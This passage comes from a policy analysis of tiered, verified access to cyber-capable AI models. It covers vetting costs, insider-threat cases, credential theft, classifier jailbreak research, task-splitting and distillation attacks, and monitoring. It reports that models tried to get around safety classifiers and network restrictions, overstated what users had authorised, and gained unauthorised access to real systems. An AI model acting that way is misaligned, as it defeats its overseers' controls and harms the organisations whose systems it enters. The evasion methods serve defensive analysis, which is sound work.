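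| Shadow Brokers | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | NSA tools that attackers reused |
| Martin | Several agencies' secrets | Checks on material leaving the workplace | Nearly 20 years | Up to 50 terabytes |
| Pho | Secret projects in the NSA's hacking unit | Checks on material leaving the workplace | About five years | Secret files, which led the NSA to abandon initiatives |
| Williams | Isolated network holding exploits | Approval for copying code | 30 months until Trenchant learned of a leak | Eight exploit components |

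The figure for Martin's files comes from CyberScoop's *Former NSA contractor sentenced to 9 years for theft of government info*. The number of items taken is a poor measure of harm, since Williams's eight components may have been more useful to an attacker than thousands of routine reports.

The most common weakness was that people had more access than their jobs required. Administrators and support staff rarely need to read everything on a system to keep it running. The equivalent for an AI customer would be letting the person who manages accounts also use the model to write exploits. Separating those permissions would take little effort and would protect against both stolen accounts and dishonest staff.

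Employers were also poor at detecting thefts on their own. The CIA learned of its theft from WikiLeaks, Trenchant from the appearance of its product on a foreign market, and the Army from an acquaintance of Manning's. Better records would have helped, but only if somebody had reviewed them. The FBI could have found Hanssen's suspicious searches in its own database if it had looked.

Snowden and Martin were contractors who had worked for Booz Allen Hamilton (Fortune, 2017), but Hanssen, Pho and Schulte were government employees, and Manning and Teixeira served in the armed forces. A rule against contractors would therefore not have applied to most of these cases. Contractors do pose a particular difficulty because information about them is scattered. Martin kept taking material as he moved between companies and agencies, and each had only part of his history.

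### Whether the reforms worked

After Manning's leak, President Obama signed an order in October 2011 that required agencies to create insider-threat programmes and established a national task force to help them. Those measures did not stop Snowden, who began copying files the following year. By 2016 the CIA was monitoring its main office network, but not the network that held its hacking tools. The Vault 7 task force admitted that the agency had been too slow to adopt safeguards it knew it needed.

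The NSA began reforms after Snowden's leaks. In 2016 the Defense Department's inspector general found that the agency had carried out some of them, such as stronger login checks for administrators. But it had not effectively reduced the number of people with special access or permission to transfer data, and it had not fully deployed its system for monitoring privileged users. Because the reforms were incomplete, the findings don't show how well the full set of controls would have worked.

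Reality Winner's case is better evidence for keeping records. Winner began work as an NSA contractor in February 2017 with a Top Secret clearance, according to the *Government's Sentencing Memorandum* from the Justice Department. In May she printed a secret report and mailed it to a news website. After the website showed the government a copy, investigators found that only six people had printed the report and that Winner had emailed the website from her work computer. The FBI arrested her within days. The records helped investigators identify her quickly, but they did not prevent the leak or first alert the government to it.

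The Vault 7 case also provides some evidence that tighter storage helps prevent leaks. The CIA kept finished versions of its tools in a better-protected folder called Gold. It judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have Gold, partly because WikiLeaks had published older versions of tools when the newer ones in Gold would have been easier to use. But Gold held several terabytes, so its size may have deterred the thief as well as its protection.

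The later reforms are harder to judge. In 2020 Senator Ron Wyden was still asking the director of national intelligence what had changed since Vault 7, according to his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*. After Teixeira's arrest, the Defense Department ordered stricter control of secure rooms and planned a new office to oversee user monitoring, and the Air Force disciplined 15 people. A long period without another public leak would be weak evidence that the reforms worked, since Martin's thefts went unnoticed for almost two decades.

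### How rare the known cases are

More than four million people were eligible for access to classified information in the late 2010s, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. A 2017 study by Katherine Herbig for the Defense Department counted 209 Americans involved in espionage and related crimes between 1947 and 2015, or about three a year. Even allowing for changes in the number of clearance holders, the known rate is very low, at roughly one case a year per million people.

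The true rate is higher by an unknown amount, because the count leaves out spies whom nobody has caught and incidents that agencies handled privately. Famous cases also underrepresent the successes of security controls, because a theft that an employer stops on the first day rarely becomes news. The table therefore doesn't show that monitoring almost never works.

The average across all clearance holders may also understate the risk for hacking tools, because most cleared people have nothing that a broker would pay millions for. Pho, Schulte and Williams all belonged to the small community that builds such tools, and all three took material between 2010 and 2025. If that community had 10,000 members, three cases in 15 years would be one a year for every 50,000 people, more than 20 times the general rate. The 10,000 is an assumption, and choosing this group after seeing the cases exaggerates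 the difference. But a developer estimating the risk from approved exploit writers should still start with people who do similar work, and should expect some of the writers it approves to receive offers. In 2023 Operation Zero publicly advertised up to $20 million for certain phone exploits.

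## What verification costs and who pays

Developers pay to review applications and watch for misuse, while applicants pay to gather evidence and lose time waiting for a decision. The US government has vetted people for a long time, and developers can use its prices as a benchmark.

### The price of a clearance

DCSA (2025) set the following prices for agencies outside the Defense Department, for the year that began on 1 October 2026.

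| Service | Typical use | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 investigation | Low-risk jobs | $197 |
| Tier 2 investigation | Moderate-risk positions of public trust | $455 |
| Tier 3 investigation | Secret clearance | $455 |
| Tier 4 investigation | High-risk positions of public trust | $4,460 |
| Tier 5 investigation | Top Secret clearance | $5,890 |
| Continuous vetting | People who already hold a clearance | $83.40 a year |

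A Top Secret investigation costs almost 13 times as much as a Secret one, probably because it takes investigators far more time. DCSA charges $10 for an FBI fingerprint check and $12 for a credit check, but $424 to interview someone who knows the applicant and $1,139 for an in-depth interview with the applicant.

The $455 price for a Secret clearance is a minimum. If the investigation raises a concern that requires an interview, the agency pays another $1,056, and inquiries abroad add $990. DCSA is introducing a moderate tier, priced at $845 per case, that spreads these extra costs across all cases. There is a further charge for deciding whether to grant the clearance. The Defense Department pays $735 for a Secret investigation and decision together, and $6,240 for a Top Secret one.

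DCSA bills the agency that orders the investigation, so the applicant pays no fee. A private developer cannot simply buy the same service for its customers.

### How long the government takes

Between April and June 2026, investigations took an average of 57 days for moderate-risk positions, which include Secret clearances, and 82 days for high-risk ones, which include Top Secret. These figures from the Performance Accountability Council exclude the initial paperwork and the final decision. The whole process, including both steps, took 85 and 148 days in the previous quarter, against targets of 40 and 75, even without the slowest tenth of cases. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) reported longer waits for contractors in the last quarter of 2025, at 156 days for Secret and 227 for Top Secret, also without the slowest tenth.

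The backlog of initial investigations fell to about 100,000 in January 2026, an all-time low according to Overbaugh's testimony to a House committee (*Written Statement*, 2026). By June it had risen to about 121,000, or over 152,000 on the Performance Accountability Council's wider count. ClearanceJobs reported that alerts from continuous vetting had added work and that demand for new investigations, including from industry, had been high since February.

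Agencies that supplied data let about 80% of new staff start work after a preliminary check, before the final decision. In the latest quarter, that check took an average of 11 days for moderate-risk jobs and 24 for high-risk ones. Anthropic similarly lets applicants use a lower tier they qualify for while they wait for a decision.

All these times are uncertain. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), an audit for Congress, found significant reliability problems in the data that agencies report. Until this year the council also left the slowest tenth of investigations out of its averages. That method would have put the latest high-risk average at 67 days instead of 82. A developer that publishes waiting times should count every application.

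Anthropic publishes only target waiting times, such as two weeks for Red Team Access. It blames high demand for delays to Red Team reviews but doesn't say how long the delays are. Even if a review took three times the target, the applicant would wait six weeks, less than the government's average for a moderate-risk investigation. Customers who use Mythos through a cloud provider wait about five more business days after approval, and some applicants abroad may also need an export licence.

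### What the whole classification system costs

The last full official estimate of classification costs dates from 2017. The Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees classification, put the government's costs at $18.39 billion and industry's at $1.49 billion in its *2017 Report to the President*. Personnel security, which includes clearances, accounted for $2.14 billion, or 12% of the government's costs. Protecting classified computer systems cost $6.59 billion, and management, oversight and planning cost $5.45 billion.

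ISOO could not audit the figures that agencies submitted, and it soon stopped publishing a total. Unredacted's *ISOO’s FY2018 Classification Report to the President* (2019) pointed out that the 2018 report left it out, and ISOO (2020) excused agencies from filling in the cost form. Agencies still report some cost data, including spending on clearance investigations. ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) lists $1.5 billion for 2021, $714 million for 2022, about $300 million for 2023 and $983 million for 2024. ISOO's *Report for Fiscal Year 2023* (2024) called the process "useless" because agencies seemed to count differently each year.

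Overbaugh listed 426,400 Secret and 142,800 Top Secret investigations, which would cost just over $1 billion at the DCSA prices in the table. By this rough check, the figure for 2023 was probably far too low. Top Secret cases would account for about 80% of the cost, although there were only a third as many of them as Secret cases.

The costs of an access programme would probably follow a similar pattern. Deep investigations would account for most of the cost of vetting, and vetting would cost much less than the controls that follow it.

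### A budget for an access programme

Suppose a developer admits 20,000 individuals to a light tier, 1,000 organisations to a middle tier and 50 to a top tier. Each middle-tier organisation enrols 20 people and each top-tier one enrols 10, well below Anthropic's limits of 75 and 25. The programme then has 40,500 users.

The other inputs are also assumptions, including the commercial prices. Staff cost $100 an hour, including overheads. A commercial identity check costs $3. Banks verify a business by confirming its registration, identifying its owners and comparing names with sanctions lists. The budget allows $200 for this kind of check in the middle tier and $1,000 in the top tier, where ownership may be more complicated. Each user triggers one alert a month that takes a person 15 minutes to review.

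| First-year item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | 40,500 users at $3 | $121,500 |
| Light-tier reviews | 20,000 at 12 minutes | $400,000 |
| Middle-tier reviews | 1,000 at $200 plus eight hours | $1,000,000 |
| Top-tier reviews | 50 at $1,000 plus 80 hours | $450,000 |
| Reviewing alerts | 486,000 at 15 minutes | $12,150,000 |
| An investigator always on duty | 8,760 hours | $876,000 |
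| Appeals | 1,000 from individuals at one hour, 100 from organisations at ten hours | $200,000 |
| Software, legal advice and management | Fixed sum | $1,000,000 |
| **Total** | | **$16,197,500** |

That is about $400 per user. If yearly renewal costs half as much as the first review, the total falls only to $15.2 million in the second year, because vetting makes up 12% of the first-year budget. Reviewing alerts accounts for 75% of that budget and would require about 60 full-time staff.

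The software estimate could also be too low. The Defense Department began building a new system for background investigations in 2016 and expected to finish in 2019, but the project has had repeated delays, according to GAO's *Personnel Vetting* (2026).

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | First-year total |
|---|---|
| Identity checks cost $30 instead of $3 | $17.3 million |
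| Top-tier reviews take 240 hours instead of 80 | $17.0 million |
| Middle-tier reviews take 24 hours instead of eight | $17.8 million |
| Middle-tier organisations enrol 75 people instead of 20 | $32.9 million |
| Each user triggers three alerts a month | $40.5 million |
| Each user triggers one alert every three months | $8.1 million |

The total cost depends most on the number of alerts. Tripling the alerts raises it by 150%, while a tenfold error in the price of an identity check changes it by only 7%. A developer can therefore afford careful vetting, but it needs monitoring software that raises few false alarms. Limiting enrolment also saves money, since each extra user adds about $300 a year in alert reviews.

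### What government-style investigations would add

A developer might want the government to investigate its users in the same way as clearance holders. At DCSA's prices, the initial investigations for all 40,500 users would cost:

| Approach | Cost |
|---|---|
| Tier 1 for light-tier users, Tier 3 for the middle tier, Tier 5 for the top | $16.0 million |
| Tier 3 for everyone | $18.4 million |
| Tier 5 for everyone | $238.5 million |

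Matching the investigation to the access tier would roughly double the first-year budget, since the developer would still have to verify organisations and monitor use. Giving everyone a Tier 5 investigation would cost about 120 times as much as the commercial vetting in the budget and increase the government's Top Secret caseload by more than a quarter. Continuous vetting would add $3.4 million a year.

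The top tier is the exception. Tier 5 investigations for its 500 users would cost $2.9 million, though some of those users may already hold clearances. When a cleared person moves within the Defense Department, officials take about two days to accept the earlier vetting, according to the Performance Accountability Council. AI developers could likewise recognise each other's checks while still making their own decisions about access. A testing firm approved by Anthropic, for example, would not have to prove its identity and competence again to OpenAI.

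### What applicants pay

The budget leaves out applicants' own spending. If background checks cost $100 each and security keys $50, the twelve-person firm described earlier would pay $1,500 for its ten testers. Replacing the testers' own laptops with company ones might cost $10,000, and 40 hours of paperwork and setup another $4,000. The total is $15,500, or $1,550 per tester. If the firm had no certified testers, it would also have to pay for two people's training and exams, at perhaps $2,000 each.

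A bank with a 75-person testing team probably already has managed laptops, background checks and a current security certificate. If it spent the same 40 hours on the application, its cost would be about $53 per user. The same rules therefore cost the small firm about 30 times as much per user.

If the average middle-tier organisation spent $10,000, the 1,000 organisations together would spend $10 million, five times the developer's bill for vetting everyone. The 20,000 individuals would spend another $3 million if each needed a $50 key and an hour worth $100, so most of the cost of vetting would fall outside the developer's budget.

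An application fee would add to the burden on small firms while raising little money. The developer could instead recover its costs through the price of using the model, since monitoring is the largest expense and grows with use.

### Delay, privacy and applicants who give up

Suppose access saves each user time worth $50 per working day. A two-week wait for 20,000 middle-tier users then costs $10 million, and a two-day wait for the individuals costs $2 million. At the government's pace of 57 days, the middle tier's wait would cost about $41 million. Shortening the wait may therefore be worth more than saving on reviewers. Adding eight hours to every middle-tier review would cost the developer $800,000, while adding a week to the wait would cost users $5 million.

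Delays can continue after approval. Jamison reports a contractor's complaint that unresolved alerts from continuous vetting had stopped cleared employees from moving to new jobs. An AI developer that suspends accounts while it investigates alerts would cause similar delays, so it should suspend access only for serious alerts. Some permitted requests from approved users are also still blocked.

Applicants also give up privacy when they hand over identity documents and selfies. A leaked passport image is harder to deal with than a leaked password, which the owner can change. Bug hunters who work under pseudonyms have to reveal their legal names to the company.

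Retained data carries a different risk, because a security team's conversations with a model may describe unfixed flaws. Anthropic exempts only some organisations' internal work from data retention, though it also plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control. Individuals and small firms are less likely to have either option.

Some legitimate users will decide access isn't worth the trouble. The Performance Accountability Council says many qualified candidates have given up on government jobs because of vetting, but it does not estimate how many. For AI, Forrester predicts frustration and lost customers without giving a number. If 10% of the individuals in the example gave up, 2,000 defenders would lose access. The developer would also be unable to monitor those who switched to an open-weight model. Developers could show part of this loss by publishing how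 many people start an application and how many finish.

### Who finds it hardest to qualify

Some capable people cannot qualify however much they spend. Anthropic's Red Team Access excludes independent researchers. It also requires firms without a recognised credential to have been registered for at least a year, which shuts out experienced testers who have just started a company.

Applicants in countries with weak public registries face a different obstacle, because Anthropic prefers evidence from such registries. It accepts a full, dated document when no public link exists, but a reviewer then has to judge whether an unfamiliar certificate is genuine. An honest company may wait longer or be rejected because its government keeps poor records. A national computer emergency team or an established testing firm could vouch for such applicants. Anthropic already accepts membership of the Forum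 of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international network, as evidence of a firm's own standing.

Small firms are also likely to bear much of the burden when checks expand. The Defense Department has proposed examining foreign ownership of many contractors that do only unclassified work. *Expanding the Net*, an analysis by the law firm Thompson Hine, cites the department's estimate that the rule would affect about 37,740 entities, 57% of them small businesses. DCSA's yearly caseload would rise from about 2,000 to 41,000. A developer that extends organisational checks to a much larger group could face a similar jump in caseload, and small applicants are least able to withstand the resulting delays.

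### When the costs are worth paying

In the first year of the example, the developer's budget, applicants' spending and the cost of waiting total about $41 million. Supporters of verification can reasonably call that small, since WannaCry and NotPetya each caused billions of dollars in damage. A programme that prevented one $1 billion attack every 24 years would break even.

Whether the programme would save more than it costs depends largely on how many would-be attackers could switch to another model. Suppose that selling the unrestricted model to anyone would create a 20% chance each year of a $1 billion attack, and that vetting and monitoring would stop 80% of the people who might carry it out. If half of those stopped could do equal damage with another model, the programme would lower the yearly chance of an attack by eight percentage points, a benefit of $80 million, or about twice its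 cost. If nine in ten could switch, the benefit would fall to $16 million, less than the programme's cost.

The comparison changes if the developer would otherwise block the capability for everyone. Verification then makes defensive work possible but adds some risk. If access were worth $50 per user per day, the 40,500 users would gain about $466 million over a year of 230 working days. Under the same assumptions, with half the attackers able to switch, the one in five who got through would add about $20 million a year in expected damage. A value of about $7 per user per day would be enough to cover both that damage and the programme's costs.

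In biology the potential harm is much greater and far fewer people need access, so deep investigations are easier to justify. Tier 5 investigations of 200 researchers would cost about $1.2 million. If a single misuse could cause $100 billion in damage, reducing its probability by about one in 85,000 would cover that cost.

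## Enforcing tiers on a hosted model

Approving an applicant only changes an entry in the developer's records. The tier takes effect each time someone sends a request, when the provider's servers select the model and safeguards to use. An attacker can target any step of that selection, or the credentials it relies on.

### One request at four levels of access

A hospital's security engineer reads about a flaw in a file-transfer program that the hospital uses. The engineer wants to confirm that an attacker could exploit it on the hospital's server, which would justify taking the server offline that night.

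The engineer first logs in, which ties the session to an account and the account to a verified organisation. Under Anthropic's rules, an administrator must also have granted the tier to the right people, by attaching it to a custom role on the Enterprise plan or to a non-default workspace on the API. The workspace, a separate area with its own members and settings, stays inactive until it meets the tier's security requirements. In the top two tiers, every administrator takes up a seat. If the organisation exceeds its seat limit, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit.

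A classifier then examines the request. Anthropic trained Fable 5's cyber classifiers to distinguish four kinds of use:

- **Prohibited** uses, such as ransomware and evading antivirus software, help attackers far more than defenders.
- **High-risk dual use** includes writing exploits and breaking into systems, which professional testers do every day.
- **Low-risk dual use** includes finding flaws that other models or tools can already find.
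- **Benign** uses include fixing known flaws and analysing logs.

Fable 5 is meant to block the first two groups of requests, and it also blocks much of the third. The engineer's request falls into the second group because, although the flaw is already known, demonstrating it requires writing an exploit.

| | General access to Fable 5 | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
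| Grant needed | None | Role or workspace | Role or workspace | Role or workspace |
| API keys | Allowed | Must expire within seven days; banned from 15 December | Banned | Banned |
| Result | An older model answers, and the user is told | Mythos helps confirm the flaw | Mythos can also develop an exploit for an authorised test | The same, and for systems such as power grids |

The grants and keys in the table apply to customers who use Anthropic's Enterprise plan or API directly.

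A criminal could type the same question as an authorised user, so the provider relies on the tier to establish who is asking and what they are authorised to do. A claim of authorisation in the prompt is a poor substitute. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1, the document describing its safety tests, reports that the model accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. A developer should therefore record authorisation in account settings that the user cannot change through the prompt.

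Falling back to a weaker model gives ordinary users an answer while withholding the strongest capabilities. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks because the classifiers kept routing the work to Opus 4.8. The fallback is only as safe as the weaker model. Telling users about the switch also shows attackers which requests the classifier caught, but honest users still need to know which model answered them. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that outside testers had trouble telling which model they were evaluating.

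By default, Anthropic keeps the exchange for 30 days to look for patterns of misuse. If it withdraws the hospital's access, the change can take effect from the next request, provided the hospital has no other working credential.

### Long-lived keys and shared accounts

An API key works for whoever holds it. If a hospital's engineer accidentally publishes one in code, a stranger can use the hospital's tier without passing the checks the hospital passed. If the key never expires, the stranger keeps that access until somebody notices.

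A seven-day limit reduces the damage from a stolen key, but a thief sending one request a minute could still make about 10,000 requests before it expired. Anthropic therefore recommends workload identity federation, in which a program proves which computer system it is running on and receives a credential that soon expires. A thief generally has to control that system to keep getting new credentials. Anthropic's application rules ask Red Team and Specialized applicants to attest to seven-day keys, but its instructions for activating those tiers on the API require keys to be turned off altogether. The stricter rule is better, and Anthropic should state it in both places.

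If six testers share one login, the provider counts one user and cannot tell from its records which tester wrote an exploit. A tester who leaves the firm keeps access until someone changes the password, and suspending the account over one tester's misuse stops the other five from working. Physical security keys make casual sharing harder, but a team can still leave one plugged into a shared computer.

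Misuse can look like normal work. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) says that some attempted misuse involved credentials stolen from business customers, and that this is difficult to detect without monitoring for abnormal behaviour. A login from a new country is a useful clue, but it would be missing if the thief worked through the customer's own network.

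### How outsiders reached Mythos Preview

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* reported on 21 April 2026 that a handful of people had been using Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's first restricted model, without approval since 7 April, the day it was announced. They belonged to a private Discord channel devoted to finding out about unreleased AI models.

One member of the group worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group reportedly used that person's credentials to get into a system that could reach the model (SiliconANGLE, 2026). It then guessed the model's web address from the pattern Anthropic used for other models. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) traces the group's knowledge of Anthropic's practices to an earlier data leak from Mercor, a startup that helps train AI models.

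Tom's Hardware reports that the Mercor breach followed one at another supplier, LiteLLM, which allegedly resulted from fake security credentials supplied by a third company, Delve. Even if Anthropic had vetted its own contractor perfectly, a company several steps away could still have exposed it.

The group showed screenshots and a live demonstration to Bloomberg. It had used the model regularly, though reportedly not for cybersecurity, and said it was motivated by curiosity, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). It still had access when Bloomberg published its report, two weeks after the launch.

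Anthropic said in April that it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It had no evidence that the activity had spread beyond that environment or affected its core systems. By early December it had not published the results, so the public record does not show how many requests the group made, what it asked for, or when Anthropic cut it off.

It is also unclear whether the contractor was supposed to have access to Mythos Preview. If it was, an authorised insider let other people in, and the remedies are individual credentials and monitoring. If it was not, the system failed to check whether the account had permission to use that model. Keeping the web address secret does not replace this check, because anyone who has seen a few addresses can guess the next.

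David Lindner, a security executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. He also thought China had probably already obtained the model, but that was speculation, since the incident shows only that a small group of amateurs got in.

### How well safeguard classifiers hold

A classifier still screens requests when someone logs in with another person's credentials, although a thief who uses a red-team account gets its looser settings. How well the classifier resists attack depends on how many people try to bypass it, how long they have and how many harmless requests the developer is willing to block.

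Anthropic's 2025 paper *Constitutional Classifiers* showed the trade-off between blocking jailbreaks and answering harmless requests. In the first test, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, but it refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A revised version cut the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, and increased refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic then challenged the public to break it. In about 3,700 hours of attempts, four of the 339 participants passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

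The next generation needed less computing power and made fewer mistakes. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, describes a system that runs a lightweight check on all traffic and a more powerful one on whatever the first check flags. The system refused 0.05% of harmless requests. In 1,700 hours of testing, attackers found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Claude Opus 5 uses a similar design, in which the first check monitors the model's internal activity.

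In December 2025 Britain's AISI reported that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, though finding them was taking much longer. Its experts needed about ten minutes to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to break those of a model released six months later. Seven hours would put off a casual user, but a criminal group could spend that long in one working day.

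Automation may reduce the need for experts. In February 2026 AISI researchers described *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, an automated method that produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the classifier that screens requests to GPT-5. Its only feedback from each attempt is whether the classifier flagged it. The method triggers many flags while searching for a jailbreak, so the researchers recommended monitoring batches of requests as well as individual ones.

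### Fable 5 and Opus 5

Anthropic deliberately blocked more harmless requests for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so a jailbreak that has only a small effect on the classifier may let through only harmless requests.

In June, after a dispute over one jailbreak, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. That figure covers one known technique and does not predict how well the classifier will block new ones. The classifier also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. By the end of the month nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to make any model fully resistant.

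How often the classifiers interfere depends heavily on the work. Anthropic said at launch that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but outside testers found that Fable 5 fell back to the older model every time on ProgramBench, a programming benchmark. A developer that reports only an average can hide that its product is almost unusable for some professions.

*Claude Opus 5*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports Anthropic's statement that Opus 5's classifiers would trigger 85% less often. On the FrontierBench benchmark, the rate fell from 42% to 5%. Mowshowitz notes that measures of resistance to attack changed little, and asks why Anthropic could not apply the same improvement to Fable. One possible reason is that Anthropic deliberately kept cybersecurity tasks out of Opus 5's training. A weaker model does less harm if it answers a dangerous request by mistake, so its developer can accept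 a smaller safety margin. The lower rate is therefore weak evidence that the classifiers themselves are better.

Attack success rates also depend on who judges success. Franco (2026), at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, ran automated attacks on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 using 7,826 harmful requests. Franco counted an apparent jailbreak only if a majority of three other models confirmed it, because a single judge tends to report too many successes. Comparing two developers' figures makes little sense unless both developers used the same standard.

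Anthropic has proposed a severity scale that would make such comparisons easier. It scores a jailbreak on four things: how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily attackers can find it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, which reviewers may raise but not lower. If the jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, the level is 0 whatever the other scores. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that let attackers find the Log4Shell software flaw in December 2021, the month it was made public, would have been serious, but one that does so today scores 0 because every scanner detects the flaw.

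A developer could also use the scale to decide how to respond to a jailbreak. It could suspend the affected capability after a level 4 jailbreak and fix a level 1 jailbreak in the next routine update. Because attackers' other tools keep improving, the developer should rescore old jailbreaks before using them to justify a restriction.

Models can also get around the controls. According to Anthropic, its monitoring caught Opus 5 occasionally trying to circumvent safety classifiers or network restrictions to finish a user's task. Mythos 5.1 sometimes did so by overstating what the user had authorised. Such cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the internal completions Anthropic monitored, but at that rate a service handling ten million completions a day could have hundreds of them. The permission check therefore has to run outside the model, where the model's claims about authorisation cannot change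 the result.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker whose request is blocked can try again. If a classifier blocks a share *b* of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

1 − *b*ⁿ

If a classifier blocks 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% after ten attempts, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. Real attempts are not fully independent. A classifier that blocks one wording will probably block a similar one, which lowers the attacker's chances, but a skilled attacker learns from each failure, which raises them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* describes attacks in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of the same prompt in the hope that one will work.

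The provider can interrupt this by suspending an account after, say, ten flagged requests. An attacker with one account would then have a 10% chance of succeeding, but with 50 accounts the chance would rise to more than 99%. The limit therefore works only if the provider can tell, for instance from identity checks, that the same person controls all 50.

A strict limit would also affect honest users, such as a security engineer whose permitted work could trigger ten false alarms in a morning. For approved users, the provider could review the account after ten flags and suspend it only if the flagged requests look like variations on a single attack.

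### Distillation and resold accounts

The largest known campaigns to extract a hosted model's abilities used thousands of accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using a total of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distil Claude through more than 16 million exchanges.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million |
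| MiniMax | More than 13 million |

The counts and accusations come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its models. If the counts are right, the average account made fewer than 700 exchanges. A heavy user could make that many in a few weeks, so a limit on each account would have had to be very low to stop the campaign. Anthropic had to find links between accounts instead, such as shared patterns of use.

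Resellers make those links harder to see. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it said the companies had bought access through commercial resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the reseller replaced it.

The same trade could undermine tiers. A reseller could pass an identity check, obtain the defensive tier and rent the account out by the hour. The provider would see one verified person using the model for an unusually wide range of topics and at unusually varied hours. Reselling a red-team account is riskier for the seller, because whatever the buyer did would be linked to the seller's registered company. The low user limits at that level also make 16 million exchanges much harder to hide.

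Distillation is hard for Fable 5's classifier to detect, because a single request made for distillation can be an ordinary question about mathematics or programming. A successful campaign gives some of Fable 5's abilities to another model that has no access tiers, and closing the accounts it used does not remove those abilities.

### Splitting a task

Attackers can also divide a forbidden task into parts that look harmless. They might use one account to ask how a program handles memory, another to request a tool that tests the program with unusual inputs, and a third to get help understanding a crash. A developer debugging the same program might make all three requests. A provider that reviews each request separately has no good reason to block any of them, and blocking them all would make the model useless for programming.

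Misuse is even harder to detect when an attacker combines several models. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt paired a capable model that refused harmful requests with a weaker one that did not. The capable model solved difficult but harmless parts of a task, and the weaker one did the rest. Together they produced harmful results much more often than either did alone. An attacker today could send the hard parts to a hosted model and the parts it would refuse to an open-weight model. The hosted model's provider would see only harmless requests.

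Attackers already work across sessions. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one AI agent delegated attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. A provider can catch this by comparing requests over time and across accounts. To catch an attack spread across several providers, those providers would have to share information about suspicious users. Even then, they would not detect attacks that use a model running on the attacker's own computer.

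### Why monitoring conflicts with privacy terms

Comparing requests over time requires storing them. Before June 2026, some business customers had zero-data-retention contracts, under which Anthropic did not keep their prompts or the model's answers. Anthropic began to require 30 days' retention with Fable 5.

Anthropic employees can read a stored conversation only if a system has flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer asks in writing. A small group of approved reviewers does this, using software that prevents copying or downloading. A log records each viewing, and the reviewers cannot alter it. These precautions are sensible because a store of security teams' conversations would be a valuable target for an insider.

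Many regulated companies still could not accept the change. Strict rules govern who may see a law firm's privileged documents, a bank's market-sensitive information or a drug company's safety reports. A company may also have to notify all its customers and amend their contracts before another firm can store their data. Some organisations testing Fable 5 withheld their own prompts for the same reason.

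Anthropic's compromise is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it announced in September and released as a public beta in November. The customer keeps the records in its own cloud storage, encrypted with its own keys. Automated systems check a rolling window of these records for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials, and warn the customer's security team. No Anthropic employee reads the conversations. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) presents the change as a retreat from the June policy.

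The arrangement should work well when an outsider has stolen a customer's credentials, because the customer wants to catch the thief. It is much weaker against a dishonest customer, because that customer would receive the warnings about its own conduct. It could also fail if the person misusing the model runs the security team, as when Trenchant put Peter Williams in charge of investigating a leak he had caused. The warnings contain no prompts or answers, so they would be safe to share more widely. For approved exploit writers, Anthropic could require that a copy of each warning go to a second contact outside the team, and suspend access automatically if serious warnings continue.

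Anthropic's access programme for security professionals currently requires human review of flagged activity by default. Customers of Amazon's Bedrock service could not ordinarily join, because Bedrock did not support that review. Anthropic plans to admit Bedrock customers that use the new safeguards. Its own reviewers would then not cover some of the least restricted accounts. That gap is acceptable for a bank defending its own network, but Anthropic should keep human review for firms whose main business is offensive cyber work.

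Stored records do no good if nobody examines them, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler has concluded. In July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It found them by reviewing old transcripts after OpenAI made a similar disclosure. Some of the affected organisations learned what had happened only months after the earliest activity.

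When one company holds the records, outsiders also have to rely on its word. Anthropic said that its ordinary safeguards would have prevented the three incidents. In a letter to the company, US congressman Greg Casar objected that nobody else could test this without the logs (Casar, 2026). An independent auditor with access to a sample of the logs could check such claims without making customers' conversations public.

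### Giving customers the result without the model

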